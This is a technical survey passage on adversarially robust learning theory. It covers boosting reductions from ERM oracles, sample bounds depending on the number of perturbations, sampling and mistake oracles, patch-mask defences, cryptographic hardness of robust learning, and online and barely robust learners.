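The lower cut-off gets all five perturbations of one negative example wrong. Their weights rise by the same factor, so the normalized weights stay the same from then on. After three rounds, the lower cut-off has two of the three votes, and the majority vote has the best possible robust risk of 1/10. With η = 0.1, ERM returns the upper cut-off four times before it switches, and the lower one gains a majority in round 9.

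### How many rounds the game takes

A short calculation shows why this works for any class. Take one training example, and let F_t be the share of its weight on perturbations that h_t gets wrong. The total weight of its perturbations starts at |U| or less and grows by a factor of 1 + ηF_t in round t. If L of the T voters are wrong at some perturbation, that perturbation alone has weight (1 + η)^L, which cannot exceed the total:

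(1 + η)^L ≤ |U| × (1 + ηF₁) × … × (1 + ηF_T).

Taking logarithms and setting η = √(ln |U| / T) gives

L/T ≤ (F₁ + … + F_T)/T + 2√(ln |U| / T).

The left side is the share of voters that one perturbation can fool. Let q_i be the largest such share for example i.

The average of F_t over the examples is the weighted error of h_t. Let OPT_S be the lowest robust risk on the training set of any classifier in C. The classifier that achieves it has no weighted error on the examples it handles and a weighted error of at most 1 on each of the others. Its average weighted error is therefore at most OPT_S, and ERM does at least as well in every round. Hence

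average of q_i ≤ OPT_S + 2√(ln |U| / T).

Ahmadi and colleagues set the number of ERM calls to T = 32 ln |U| / ε². With 100 perturbations per example and ε = 0.1, this is 14,737 calls, and each misclassification raises a perturbation's weight by about 1.8%. At the same ε, 2^20 perturbations require about 44,400 calls, and the 3^784 perturbations of the small grey image require about 2.8 million. Halving ε quadruples the number of calls. The original theorem by Feige and colleagues requires 4m ln |U| / ε² rounds, where m is the number of training examples. For 1,000 examples with 100 perturbations each and ε = 0.1, this is about 1.8 million rounds.

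In each round, the oracle only needs to come within ε₀ of the lowest weighted error, which raises the bound on the average of q_i by ε₀. By uniform convergence, an exact ERM achieves this when run on about d/ε₀² points, up to logarithmic factors, sampled according to the weights. Each call can therefore use a small sample however large |U| is, although step 4 still updates up to m|U| weights.

### What the majority vote costs

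The majority vote can be wrong on example i only if at least half of the voters are wrong at the same perturbation, so that q_i is at least 1/2. Such an example adds 1 to the vote's number of failures but may add only 1/2 to the sum of the q_i. The robust risk of the vote on the training set is therefore at most twice the average of q_i:

2·OPT_S + 4√(ln |U| / T).

With the chosen T, the second term is about 0.71ε. Ahmadi and colleagues give it as ε/2 in their proof, but the theorem still holds because a larger constant in the sample size makes up for the slip. The rest of ε covers the difference between the training set and new examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the vote's robust risk is then at most 2·OPT + ε.

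The vote's robust risk can be twice that of each voter. Suppose half of the voters fail on one tenth of the examples and the other half fail on a different tenth. Each voter has a robust risk of 10%, but the vote is tied on 20% of the examples and can be wrong on all of them.

A randomized predictor avoids this loss by drawing one voter at random for each input and giving that voter's answer. Suppose the adversary knows all the voters but must choose its perturbation without knowing which one will be drawn. It then succeeds on example i with probability at most q_i, and the average of q_i is at most OPT_S plus a small term. In the tied example, the randomized predictor therefore errs on 10% of inputs instead of 20%. Feige and colleagues prove a guarantee of this form. An adversary that could see the draw, or repeat its attack until a vulnerable voter came up, would succeed much more often.

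The random draw is not always better than the majority vote. In the earlier example with nine points and three voters, each voter gets one perturbation of every example wrong. A randomized predictor would err a third of the time, while the majority vote makes no errors. If the class contained only those three classifiers, OPT would be 1 and the bound of 2·OPT + ε would be useless. The proof allows a better benchmark than OPT, the lowest average of q_i that any mixture of classifiers in C can achieve, which is 1/3 in this example.

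### From the number of perturbations to its logarithm

The bound on the number of training examples is

m = O( (d ln² |U| / ε⁴) × ln(ln |U| / ε²) + ln(1/δ)/ε² ).

One factor of ln |U| comes from the number of classifiers in the majority vote, T, which is proportional to ln |U| / ε². A majority vote of T members of C belongs to a class of VC dimension O(d T ln T). The other factor comes from robust risk, which depends on the set of examples where a classifier fails. A training set of m examples has at most m|U| perturbations, and by the Sauer–Shelah lemma a class of VC dimension d can label them in at most about (m|U|)^d ways. These labels determine where a classifier fails, so there are at most as many failure sets as labelings, and all 2^m failure sets can occur only while m is at most of order d log |U|.

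With d = 10, ε = 0.1 and every hidden constant set to 1, the formula gives about 13 million examples for |U| = 100 perturbations and about 139 million for |U| = 2^20.

These numbers are large, but the earlier bounds either covered fewer classes or grew much faster with |U|. The sample bound of Feige and colleagues depends on the logarithm of the number of classifiers in C, so it covers only finite classes. In 2018, Attias and colleagues extended it to infinite classes, with a factor of |U| log |U|. The 2022 journal version, *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning*, reduced |U| to log |U| by counting failure patterns, and Ahmadi and colleagues use the same count. However, the guarantee in that version assumes a robust ERM oracle. Ahmadi and colleagues go back to an ordinary ERM, which requires more examples.

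The table leaves out δ and smaller logarithms:

| Result | Black box | Output | Robust risk | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feige and colleagues, 2015 | ERM | Random mixture | OPT + ε | log(size of C)/ε⁴ |
| Attias and colleagues, 2018 | ERM | Random mixture | OPT + ε | d \|U\|/ε² |
| Attias and colleagues, 2022 | Robust ERM, one call | Member of C | OPT + ε | d log \|U\|/ε² |
| Ahmadi and colleagues, 2024 | ERM | Majority vote | 2·OPT + ε | d log² \|U\|/ε⁴ |
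| Montasser, 2026 | Robust ERM | Vote among votes | OPT + ε | d/ε² |

Montasser's 2023 thesis contains the same theorem as the 2024 paper. He writes there that it is an open question whether an ERM-based algorithm can learn from a number of examples that does not depend on |U|, as the two-loop reduction does in the realizable case.

### Matching the best robust risk with a robust ERM

The last row of the table is a corollary in the August 2026 preprint on bagging. Montasser combines the realizable bagging theorem with a 2019 reduction from the agnostic case to the realizable one:

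1. Call the robust ERM oracle once on the whole training set. Keep the examples on which the returned classifier is right at every perturbation, and discard the rest.
2. Run a boosting algorithm on the examples that remain. As the weak learner, use bagging with its error and failure probability both fixed at 1/3.
3. Output the majority vote of the bagged votes.

The examples kept in step 1 form the largest subset that some classifier in C labels correctly under every perturbation, so the data in step 2 are realizable. Boosting continues until the vote is correct on every perturbation of every remaining example. The vote can therefore fail only on the discarded examples, and its robust risk on the training set is at most OPT_S. The bound has no factor of 2 because the robust ERM determines which examples to discard before boosting begins.

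With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust risk on new examples is at most

OPT + O( √( (d log² m + log(1/δ)) / m ) ),

after at most O(d* (log m + log(1/δ))) robust ERM calls. The size of the perturbation sets does not appear, and they may be infinite. Sample compression accounts for the two logarithms. Each bagged vote depends on O(d) examples and boosting takes O(log m) rounds, so a fixed rule can rebuild the final vote from O(d log m) stored examples. The compression bound then adds another log m.

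With d = 10 and every hidden constant set to 1, about 140,000 examples reduce the excess over OPT to 10 percentage points. The ERM-based bound above requires 13 million examples, even with only 100 perturbations per example, and also allows twice the best robust risk.

### What an ordinary ERM can achieve

Only step 1 of this method needs more than an ordinary learner. On the remaining examples, ZeroRobustLoss can replace the robust ERM if |U| is finite, as it does in the realizable case.

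An ordinary ERM can check whether some classifier in C correctly classifies every perturbation of every example in a given subset. Such a classifier exists exactly when the ERM makes no errors on the inflated subset. The difficulty is the number of subsets to check. If the learner has to discard 10 of 1,000 examples, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose them.

Another exhaustive search goes through the inflated points one at a time and keeps a list of all the labellings that C can produce on the points so far. It takes one ERM call to check whether C can produce a labelling extended to the next point. At the end, the list contains every labelling that C can produce on the inflated points, and the search picks the one with the lowest robust risk. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, the list never has more than about (em|U|/d)^d entries. For 1,000 examples with 100 perturbations each and d = 10,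 the bound on the number of calls is about 10^49.

An ordinary ERM can reach OPT + ε for any finite |U| if the number of calls does not matter, since either search ends with a robust ERM solution. The algorithm of Feige and colleagues reaches OPT + ε with far fewer calls, but only for a randomized predictor that draws its voter after the attack. For a single fixed classifier, Ahmadi and colleagues prove an efficient guarantee of 2·OPT + ε, and no method in the table improves on it with an ordinary ERM.

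Agnostic boosting turns a learner that is only slightly better than guessing on noisy data into one that nearly matches the best error rate in the class. Running it on the inflated dataset doesn't solve the problem, because the error rate there is an average over perturbations. On the ten examples above, even a perfect agnostic booster could return the upper cut-off, because four errors are better than five by this measure. To get a different answer, the algorithm has to change the weights within each example, as the game does. Agnostic boosting could still be useful inside the game, as an approximate substitute for the exact ERM in step 3.

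### Which examples bear the errors

If some errors are unavoidable, where they fall also matters. Ahmadi and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that records video while an adversary attacks individual frames. An average robust error of 1% could be a serious problem if all the errors fell on adjacent frames.

They therefore divide the examples into g groups and compare each group's robust risk with OPT_max, the lowest worst-group robust risk of any classifier in C. An outer loop shifts weight towards groups with high robust risk and runs the game on the reweighted examples. This loop takes 9 ln g / ε² rounds, each with 36 ln |U| / ε² ERM calls. For ten groups, 100 perturbations and ε = 0.1, that is about 34 million calls in total. The final classifier does not need group labels for new inputs.

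The theorem bounds each group's robust risk on the training set by 2(OPT_max + ε), but its proof has a gap. It bounds the robust risk of each inner majority vote by the average error of the voters, although the vote's risk can be twice that average. The outer vote then doubles the bound again, so the proof as written supports a factor of 4. It would give a factor of 2 if the outer loop updated the group weights using the average of q_i in each group and the algorithm output a single vote among the classifiers from all rounds.

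### Masks in place of patches

A patch attack covers part of an image with a pattern of the adversary's choice, such as a printed sticker on an object. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels and 256 values per channel has 2^24,576 possible designs, even in one fixed position. The game would need about 55 million calls at ε = 0.1, and there would be too many weights to list.

PatchCleanser, a 2022 defence by Chong Xiang, Saeed Mahloujifar and Prateek Mittal, replaces the patches with a small set of masks. Each mask blanks out a block of the image, and every possible patch must lie entirely under at least one mask. At test time, PatchCleanser applies a first mask to the image and then adds each second mask in turn. If the classifier gives the same label for every second mask, PatchCleanser accepts that label. Otherwise it tries another first mask.

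Suppose the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. If the first mask covers the patch, the answer is correct for every second mask, so all the answers agree. If the first mask leaves some of the patch visible, one of the second masks covers the patch, and the answer for that pair is correct. If all the answers agree in this case, they must therefore all be correct. So at least one first mask passes the test, and any first mask that passes gives the right label.

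A classifier that is robust to pairs of masks is therefore robust to all patches, including ones nobody has listed. The perturbation set U(x) now contains only the masked versions of x. With 36 masks, for example, there are 666 different pairs, counting each mask paired with itself. The game then needs about 20,800 calls at ε = 0.1, and the inflated dataset for 1,000 images has 666,000 points.

Xiang and co-workers train the classifier by adding random pairs of masks to the training images and running ERM. This works if some classifier labels every image correctly under every pair, but two masks can hide the part of an image that determines its label. ERM may then spread its errors over many images, as it does with the cut-offs. Ahmadi and colleagues propose replacing this training step with the game, which gives a robust risk against patches of at most 2·OPT + ε.

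OPT is the best robust risk against masks, which may be higher than the best robust risk against patches. If every classifier in C fails under some pair of masks on at least 10% of images, the bound on the risk from patches is at least 20%, even if the actual risk is lower. Ahmadi and colleagues doubt that boosting would help large neural networks, because such networks have high capacity. They present the algorithm as a proof of concept for robust learning with plain ERM and do not firmly recommend it for these networks.

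## How the algorithm gets at the perturbations

The boosting reduction makes few calls to the base learner, but it can still be slow because, between calls, it has to reweight the perturbations, draw datasets from them and check votes against them. How long this takes depends on how the algorithm can access the perturbation sets.

### What an explicit list costs

The simplest kind of access is an explicit list of the inflated dataset. In the example with 1,000 training examples and 2^20 perturbations each, the weights take up about 4 GB at four bytes each, and each of the 2,327 boosting rounds evaluates a new classifier on about a billion points. The total is 2.4 trillion evaluations, which is slow but possible, taking about 28 days at a million per second. For 1,000 of the small grey images, the list would have about 10^377 entries, too many for any computer to store.

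Montasser and colleagues are mainly concerned that time and memory grow linearly with |U|. The number of calls also grows with log |U|, but this worries them less because log |U| is only the number of bits needed to write down one perturbation. In practice, perturbation sets are often infinite and described by a rule, such as "every image within this distance of the original". The researchers therefore ask which operations on U an algorithm needs.

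### The sampling oracle

Their first answer is a sampling oracle. Its input is an example x and an energy function E, which assigns a number to every possible input. Each input z then has the weight e^(E(z)), and the oracle performs two operations:

- (a) It draws a perturbation from U(x) at random, with probabilities proportional to these weights.
- (b) It computes the probability that an input drawn from the whole input space, again in proportion to the weights, lies in U(x).

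This is enough to simulate boosting because the weights follow a simple formula. Every correct vote multiplies a point's weight by e^(−2α), so before rescaling, a perturbation z of an example with label y has the weight e^(E(z)), where

E(z) = −2α × (number of voters so far that answer y at z).

There are two such functions, one for each label. The algorithm can compute any point's weight from the stored voters when needed, so it never has to store a table of weights.

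To draw a point from the inflated dataset, the algorithm first uses operation (b) to get the total weight of each training example's perturbations, then picks an example with probability proportional to that total. It then uses operation (a) to pick one of that example's perturbations. For the 1,000 grey images, this takes 1,000 uses of operation (b) in each of about 97,000 rounds, or 97 million in total, and avoids storing 10^377 weights.

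Operation (b) needs a small correction. It returns the weight of U(x) as a fraction of the weight of the whole input space. The weight of the whole space differs between the two energy functions, so the fractions for a positive and a negative example are not comparable. The simulation works if the oracle instead returns the total weight of U(x).

The reduction also has to check that the short vote left after sparsification is right at every perturbation. Ordinary sampling could easily miss a single error among 3^784 perturbations, so the reduction uses a different energy function, with E(z) equal to ln |U| + ln 99 where the vote is wrong and 0 where it is right. A single perturbation where the vote is wrong then has at least 99 times the total weight of those where it is right, so if one exists, operation (a) returns such a perturbation with probability at least 99%.

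### When sampling is easy and when it is hard

Montasser and colleagues don't give an example of a perturbation set for which this oracle is efficient, but it is efficient for the small grey images if the classifiers are simple enough. Suppose the base learner only returns classifiers that compare a single pixel with a cut-off. The number of correct votes at a perturbation is then a sum with one term per pixel, so the perturbation's weight is a product with one factor per pixel. The oracle can therefore draw each pixel separately, and with three values per pixel it needs at most 3 × 784 = 2,352 numbers to handle 3^784 perturbations.

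For example, take an image with two pixels and the label +1, and suppose that a correct vote halves a point's weight. The first pixel has the value 100. One voter answers +1 if this pixel is above 99.5, and another answers +1 if it is above 100.5. The values 99, 100 and 101 therefore get the factors 1, 1/2 and 1/4, which sum to 1.75. The second pixel has the value 50, and one voter answers +1 if it is above 50.5. The values 49, 50 and 51 get the factors 1, 1 and 1/2, which sum to 2.5. The oracle can then compute the total weight of all nine perturbations as 1.75 × 2.5 = 4.375 without listing them.

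Checking the vote is just as easy, because the worst perturbation gives each pixel the value at which most of its voters are wrong. But in the outer loop of the 2020 reduction, the voters are majority votes over several pixels, so the weights no longer split into factors. Bagging with ZeroRobustLoss avoids this problem because it uses only the inner loop.

Sampling becomes hard when the classifiers combine many pixels, even if U stays simple. Suppose each pixel has only two allowed values. A perturbation then assigns true or false to 784 variables, and a neural network can compute any logical formula in these variables. Finding a perturbation that the network misclassifies is as hard as finding values that make the formula true. This is the satisfiability problem, which has no known efficient algorithm. Operation (b) is harder still, because with a suitable energy function it counts all the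 solutions.

### The mistake oracle

Montasser and colleagues consider a mistake oracle more realistic. Given a classifier and a labelled example, this oracle either confirms that the classifier is right at every perturbation of the example or returns a perturbation where the classifier is wrong. A sampling oracle can do the same through the check with the special energy function, up to a small probability of failure, so the mistake oracle is the weaker of the two.

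The learning algorithm needs no description of U if it has a mistake oracle, which *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* calls a perfect attack oracle. The paper points out that this makes it easy to combine several kinds of attack. For example, to cover stickers and rotations, one builds an oracle for each and calls them in turn. But someone still has to specify U inside each oracle, and the paper notes that a perfect attack is generally intractable even for simple perturbation sets. The attacks practitioners use are only approximate mistake oracles.

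In the realizable case, the obvious way to use a mistake oracle with an ERM is to run the ERM, query the oracle for a mistake on each training example, add every perturbation it returns to the dataset, and repeat. The ERM fits everything already in the dataset, so each mistake is a new perturbation. The procedure therefore reaches zero robust training error after at most m|U| mistakes.

### A hidden split of the perturbations

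Montasser and colleagues claim that a linear dependence on |U| is unavoidable here. They say that for every reduction there are perturbation sets, a target class and an ERM with VC dimension 1 such that the reduction needs at least |U| calls to the mistake oracle.

The proof sketch uses two training examples, x⁻ with label −1 and x⁺ with label +1, and a pool of 2k other points. A random half of the pool becomes the perturbations of x⁻, and the other half those of x⁺. Each example also counts as its own perturbation, so |U| = k + 1. The reduction is given the pool but not how it was split.

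A call to the mistake oracle reveals the correct label of at most one pool point. The ERM is supposed to be no more helpful. It arranges the points in a hidden order, with those belonging to x⁻ before those belonging to x⁺, and its classifiers are the cut-offs in this order, which have VC dimension 1. It returns the earliest cut-off among those with the fewest errors on a dataset. According to the sketch, one call moves the cut-off by at most one position. The reduction may start with k wrong labels and can correct only about one per round, so it needs at least k = |U| − 1 rounds, one fewer than claimed.

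The difference of one hardly matters, but the step about the ERM is a more serious problem. The sketch asserts it without proof, and it fails if the reduction sends the ERM a pool point with a guessed label. Suppose the reduction asks for a classifier that gives −1 to a single point p. Any such classifier also gives −1 to all the points before p, so the ERM's answer reveals which points these are. Two calls to the mistake oracle, one for each example, then show whether the cut-off is too early or too late. The reduction can continue with a random point on the correct side, as in a binary search. For |U| = 2^20, it finds the split after a few dozen ERM calls on average, with at most two attack queries each, whereas the claim requires about a million.

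### A linear bound that holds

The linear bound does hold, at least for deterministic reductions, if the pool is much larger. Let the inputs be all the points on a line and the class all the cut-offs, which again has VC dimension 1. The reduction knows this class, so an ERM tells it nothing new. Put x⁻ at 0 and x⁺ at 1. The oracle can then choose the perturbations as it goes along, as long as its answers stay consistent:

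| Attack query | Answer | Where the true cut-off can still be |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 0.5, example x⁺ | Wrong at 0.4 | Between 0 and 0.4 |
| Cut-off at 0.2, example x⁻ | Wrong at 0.3 | Between 0.3 and 0.4 |
| Cut-off at 0.35, example x⁺ | Wrong at 0.34 | Between 0.3 and 0.34 |

Each answer uses up one perturbation and leaves an interval in which nothing is decided yet. If the reduction submits a classifier that labels this whole interval correctly for the example in question and makes no mistake on the known perturbations, the oracle confirms that the classifier is robust. This answer stays true because all later perturbations come from inside the interval.

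If the reduction stops after fewer than |U| − 1 queries, both examples still have room for another perturbation. We can pick any point in the remaining interval and make it a perturbation of x⁻ if the output labels it +1, or of x⁺ if the output labels it −1. Either way, the output fails on one of the two examples, although some cut-off is robust on both. A deterministic reduction would behave the same way if these perturbation sets had been fixed from the start, so it needs at least |U| − 1 attack queries.

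A reduction that is given |U| can handle the two examples with exactly this many queries. It repeatedly submits the classifier that outputs +1 everywhere except at x⁻ and the perturbations of x⁻ found so far, and each query about x⁻ reveals one more perturbation.

A binary search among n positions takes only about log₂ n steps, so a bound linear in |U| requires a pool exponentially larger than |U|, and the original pool of 2k points is too small. An algorithm can still avoid the dependence on |U| if its base learner is an online learner with a limit on its total number of mistakes, but no such learner exists for cut-offs on a line.

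### Easy to learn, intractable to learn robustly

Robust learning can be intractable even when the perturbations are easy to access. In *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (2019), Bubeck, Lee and colleagues constructed classification tasks that efficient algorithms can learn in the ordinary sense but not robustly.

A shortage of data does not explain the difficulty. Bubeck and colleagues show that if a robust classifier exists among finitely many candidates, a learner with unlimited computing time can find one using a number of examples proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidates. The bagging bound confirms this for the realizable case, and Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that in the agnostic case, too, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning.

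The first hardness result of Bubeck and colleagues concerns statistical query algorithms, which use averages over the distribution instead of individual examples. Many standard methods, including stochastic gradient descent, fit this description. The learning task uses two distributions that are well separated in a few random directions of a high-dimensional space and resemble ordinary Gaussian noise in all the others. Any statistical query algorithm needs exponentially many queries to learn a robust classifier for this task, even if the averages are exponentially precise. The result requires no unproven assumption, but it doesn't cover every algorithm.

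The second result covers all efficient algorithms but depends on a cryptographic assumption. It uses a pseudorandom generator by Lenore Blum, Manuel Blum and Michael Shub, which turns a short random seed into a long string of bits by repeatedly taking square roots modulo N, the product of two large primes. At each step it takes the root that is itself a square modulo N and outputs 1 if that root is odd and 0 if it is even. With N = 77, for example, starting from 4 gives the roots 9, 25, 16 and 4, and so the bits 1, 1, 0, 0. These roots are easy to find for anyone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11. The quadratic residuosity assumption is that no efficient algorithm can distinguish squares modulo N from non-squares that pass a simple preliminary test. It implies that, when the primes are large, nobody without the two factors can efficiently tell the generator's output from random bits.

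One class consists of seeds followed by the generator's output, and the other of random strings. Bubeck and colleagues add one coordinate that reveals the label. An ordinary learner can use this coordinate alone, but a robust learner cannot rely on it because the adversary can change it. Without it, the learner would have to break the generator.

### A repaired construction

The task was also supposed to have an efficient robust classifier, which uses the two primes to recompute the output from the seed. But the adversary can change the seed too, as Akshay Degwekar and Vinod Vaikuntanathan pointed out. Bubeck and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their published version. The classifier could try every possible correction of the seed, but this is efficient only if the adversary changes a small, fixed number of bits.

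Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, repair the construction with an error-correcting code, which stores a message with enough redundancy to recover it from a damaged copy. They also give a simpler task based on a pseudorandom function F. With a secret key, F is easy to compute, but without the key its values look like coin flips. An example is built in three steps:

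1. Pick a random string s and compute the bit F(s).
2. Encode s together with F(s) for the first class, or together with the opposite bit for the second class.
3. Put a bit in front that gives the label.

An ordinary learner reads the first bit. A classifier that has the key ignores this bit, decodes the rest and compares the stored bit with F(s). This works even after an adversary has changed an eighth of all the bits. Once the adversary erases the first bit, a learner without the key has to predict F on new strings, and no efficient learner can do this noticeably better than chance. The only assumption is that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography needs at least this assumption.

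Degwekar and colleagues also prove a converse: if a task has an efficient robust classifier but no efficient algorithm can learn one, the task can be used to build a one-way function. They would find it very surprising if natural tasks such as image classification produced cryptography, so they suggest that robust classifiers for such tasks may be efficiently learnable by algorithms nobody has found yet. Bubeck and colleagues suggest instead that adversarial examples may be an unavoidable by-product of limited computation, although they leave open whether their result extends to natural distributions. The converse doesn't settle this disagreement because it only covers a strong form of hardness, where one efficient adversary defeats every efficient learner, and a natural task could be hard in a weaker sense.

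### Why few calls do not make these tasks easy

The boosting reduction needs a stronger learner than the one available in these hard tasks. It calls a PAC learner that must succeed on every distribution that some classifier in C fits perfectly, including the reweighted inflated datasets that the reduction constructs. In the hard tasks, the ordinary learner only has to succeed on the original examples, where the first bit gives the label. The tasks are therefore consistent with the reduction, even though they have an efficient ordinary learner and the reduction needs few calls.

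The task with the pseudorandom function shows the difference even with the smallest useful perturbation set. Suppose the adversary can change only the first bit, so |U| = 2. A list of all the perturbations is just twice as long as the training set, and both oracles are trivial to build. With 1,000 examples, ZeroRobustLoss needs only 852 rounds. But the learner that reads the first bit is right on exactly half of the 2,000 inflated points, so its error in the first round is 1/2. That is above the limit of 1/3, so the reduction discards its classifier every time.

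A real PAC learner for the class would not have this problem. The class contains one classifier for each possible key, and each of them ignores the first bit. A PAC learner must therefore also succeed when the first bit is always 0 and carries no information. It would then have to predict F without the key, so under the assumption it cannot be efficient. The 852 rounds would still be enough, but no efficient algorithm can carry out the calls.

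The reduction therefore turns an efficient PAC learner into an efficient robust one when the perturbation sets are small enough to list. For larger sets, Montasser notes that an efficient robust ERM is enough in the realizable case, because bagging needs little computation beyond its calls to the ERM. In the agnostic case, he also requires an efficient way to evaluate a classifier's robust loss, that is, to check whether any allowed perturbation makes it misclassify.

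## Base learners that remove the dependence on the number of perturbations

If a reduction can rely only on its base learner's PAC guarantee, the number of calls it needs grows with log |U|. Two kinds of base learner have stronger guarantees that avoid this growth. An online learner makes a limited number of mistakes on any sequence of examples, and a barely robust learner is already robust on a small fraction of the data.

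### Learning from successful attacks

An online learner receives examples one at a time. It predicts each label, sees the correct one and may then change its classifier. It has mistake bound M if it makes at most M wrong predictions on any sequence of examples, however long, that some classifier in C labels correctly. This bound holds even if an adversary chooses the sequence, whereas a PAC guarantee covers only random examples from a fixed distribution.

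Montasser and colleagues combine an online learner with a mistake oracle. In the realizable case, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the online learner's initial classifier.
2. Take the next training example and ask the mistake oracle to attack the current classifier on it.
3. If the attack succeeds, give the online learner the perturbation with the example's label, so that it updates its classifier.
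4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one classifier has survived (1/ε) log(M/δ) examples in a row, and output that classifier.

Some classifier in C correctly labels every perturbation of every training example, so it correctly labels everything the online learner receives. The learner mislabeled each perturbation it received, so it receives at most M of them, however large |U| is. The algorithm therefore goes through at most M + 1 classifiers.

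A classifier with robust risk above ε survives k new examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^k, which is at most e^(−εk). For the k in step 4, this is δ/M. The probability that any of the classifiers survives undeservedly is therefore about δ, and exactly δ if M + 1 replaces M in the logarithm, as it does in the proof. The theorem gives a single bound for the number of training examples, calls to the online learner and attack queries:

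2 (M/ε) log(M/δ).

The learner updates its classifier at most M times, and all other attack queries only confirm that a classifier is robust on an example. The perturbation sets may be infinite because the algorithm never lists them.

### OR functions

Montasser and colleagues apply the theorem to OR functions on n bits, each of which outputs +1 if at least one bit in a chosen subset is 1. This class has mistake bound M = n, which a simple learner achieves. The learner starts with the OR of all n bits, and whenever it wrongly predicts +1, it drops every bit that is 1 in that input. Every bit that the correct function uses is 0 in an input with label −1, so the learner never drops any of those bits. It therefore never wrongly predicts −1, and each mistake removes at least one of the n bits.

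For example, suppose there are 100 bits and the adversary can set the first 50 however it likes, so |U| is 2^50, or about 10^15. The data are realizable if the label is an OR of some of the other 50 bits. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 15,200 examples, and the final classifier has to be robustly correct on 76 in a row. The learner makes at most 100 updates, whereas on the same number of examples ZeroRobustLoss would take about 5,000 boosting rounds, each with at least one call to its base learner.

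### Why a finite mistake bound is a strong demand

The VC dimension of the OR functions is also n, because they can assign every possible labeling to the n inputs that contain a single 1. In general, M is at least d, because an adversary can present d points to which C can assign every possible labeling, and declare each prediction wrong. But M can be much larger than d.

Cut-offs on the real line have VC dimension 1 but no finite mistake bound. Suppose the correct cut-off is somewhere between 0 and 1, and the adversary chooses 0.5 as the first input. If the learner predicts +1, the adversary labels it −1, so the cut-off must be above 0.5, and the next input is 0.75. If the learner instead predicts −1 for 0.5, the adversary labels it +1, and the next input is 0.25. This can go on forever with every prediction wrong, because an interval of possible cut-offs always remains. A PAC learner doesn't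 face this problem because random examples don't keep getting closer to the cut-off.

M is always finite when there are finitely many possible inputs. The halving algorithm predicts the majority label of the remaining classifiers, so each mistake eliminates at least half of them. For cut-offs on a grid with about a million positions, this takes at most 20 mistakes. In general, the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits the number of different classifiers on N inputs, so M is at most d log₂(eN/d). For images with 28 by 28 pixels and 256 grey values, N is 2^6272, so M is at most about 62,700 for a class with d = 10. This bound depends on log N instead of |U|, but log N is at least log |U|. The halving algorithm must also keep track of every remaining classifier, which is rarely practical.

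The halving algorithm can need few updates on a small class. In the construction behind the log |U| lower bound, with |U| = 2^20 and error 1/3, a reduction must call its PAC learner at least 8 times. But the class contains only eight classifiers, so a halving algorithm that knows them makes at most 3 mistakes. The lower bound doesn't apply to the halving algorithm because its mistake bound is a stronger guarantee than the PAC guarantee.

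A class without a finite mistake bound can still work if the data lie far enough from the decision boundary, because the proof only needs a mistake bound on the perturbations that the oracle returns. The perceptron, an online algorithm for learning linear classifiers, makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes if every input it receives has length at most R and some linear classifier through the origin labels all of them correctly, with each at least γ from its boundary. If such a classifier is robust at radius 2γ and the adversary can move inputs by at most γ, every perturbation is labeled correctly and lies at least γ from the boundary. With R = 10 and γ = 0.5, the perceptron makes at most 400 mistakes.

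### Building the online learner from an ERM oracle

A reduction may have only an ERM oracle and no online learner. Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2025), in *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls in Online and Transductive Online Learning*, study online learners that can access the class only through such an oracle. For a learner that knows the whole class, the best mistake bound is the class's Littlestone dimension, L. Earlier algorithms by Assos and co-workers and by Kozachinskiy and Steifer use only an ERM oracle and make at most 2^O(L) mistakes. Attias and colleagues prove that this exponential dependence is unavoidable, because every learner that makes finitely many ERM calls makes on the order of 2^L mistakes on some classes.

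These results concern ordinary online learning, but substituting the upper bound, M = 2^O(L), into the theorem of Montasser and colleagues gives a robust learner that needs only an ordinary ERM and a mistake oracle. The number of examples and attack queries it needs does not depend on |U|. This works for any class with finite L, but the mistake bound can be large. For cut-offs on a grid with a million positions, L is 20, so 2^L is about a million, compared with 20 mistakes for a learner that knows the class. The lower bound doesn't automatically apply to robust learning, because there the adversary chooses only the perturbations, while the training examples are random.

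### Learners that are robust on a fraction of the data

Many trained classifiers are accurate on unaltered inputs but robust on only some of them. In *Boosting Barely Robust Learners*, Blum, Montasser and colleagues (2022) cite a leaderboard where the best robust accuracy at the time was about 66% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 38% on the larger ImageNet collection. They ask whether a learner that is robust on, say, 10% of the data can produce a classifier that is robust on nearly all of it.

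The answer depends on a larger perturbation set, which for an input x contains every input that shares a perturbation with x. If U(x) is a ball of radius γ, the larger set is a ball of radius 2γ, because two balls of radius γ overlap when their centres are at most 2γ apart. A classifier is called stable at x if it gives the same label to every input in the larger set for x.

A barely robust learner with parameter β returns, with high probability, a classifier that is stable on at least a fraction β of the examples and has low ordinary error. It must do so for every distribution on which the correct classifier is perfectly robust to U. Stability alone is trivial, since a classifier that always answers +1 is stable everywhere.

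### Answer where stable, retrain on the rest

The boosting algorithm, β-RoBoost, turns each classifier h into a selective one that can abstain. Given a possibly altered input z, the selective classifier outputs a label if h assigns that label to every original input that an adversary could have turned into z. Otherwise it abstains. When the perturbation sets are balls of radius γ, this means checking whether h is constant within distance γ of z.

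If h is stable at x, the selective classifier answers h(x) at every perturbation of x. If h is not stable at x, an adversary can make the selective classifier abstain but cannot make it give an answer other than h(x), because x is one of the possible originals of the perturbed input. The selective classifier therefore gives a wrong answer only if h is wrong on the unaltered example.

The algorithm repeats three steps for up to T rounds:

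1. Draw new examples and keep those on which an adversary can make every earlier selective classifier abstain, until there are enough for one call. If this takes more than 4/ε draws per kept example on average, stop, because few such examples remain.
2. Run the barely robust learner on the examples kept.
3. Add the selective version of the returned classifier to the end of a chain.

At test time, the prediction is the first answer from any classifier in the chain that does not abstain.

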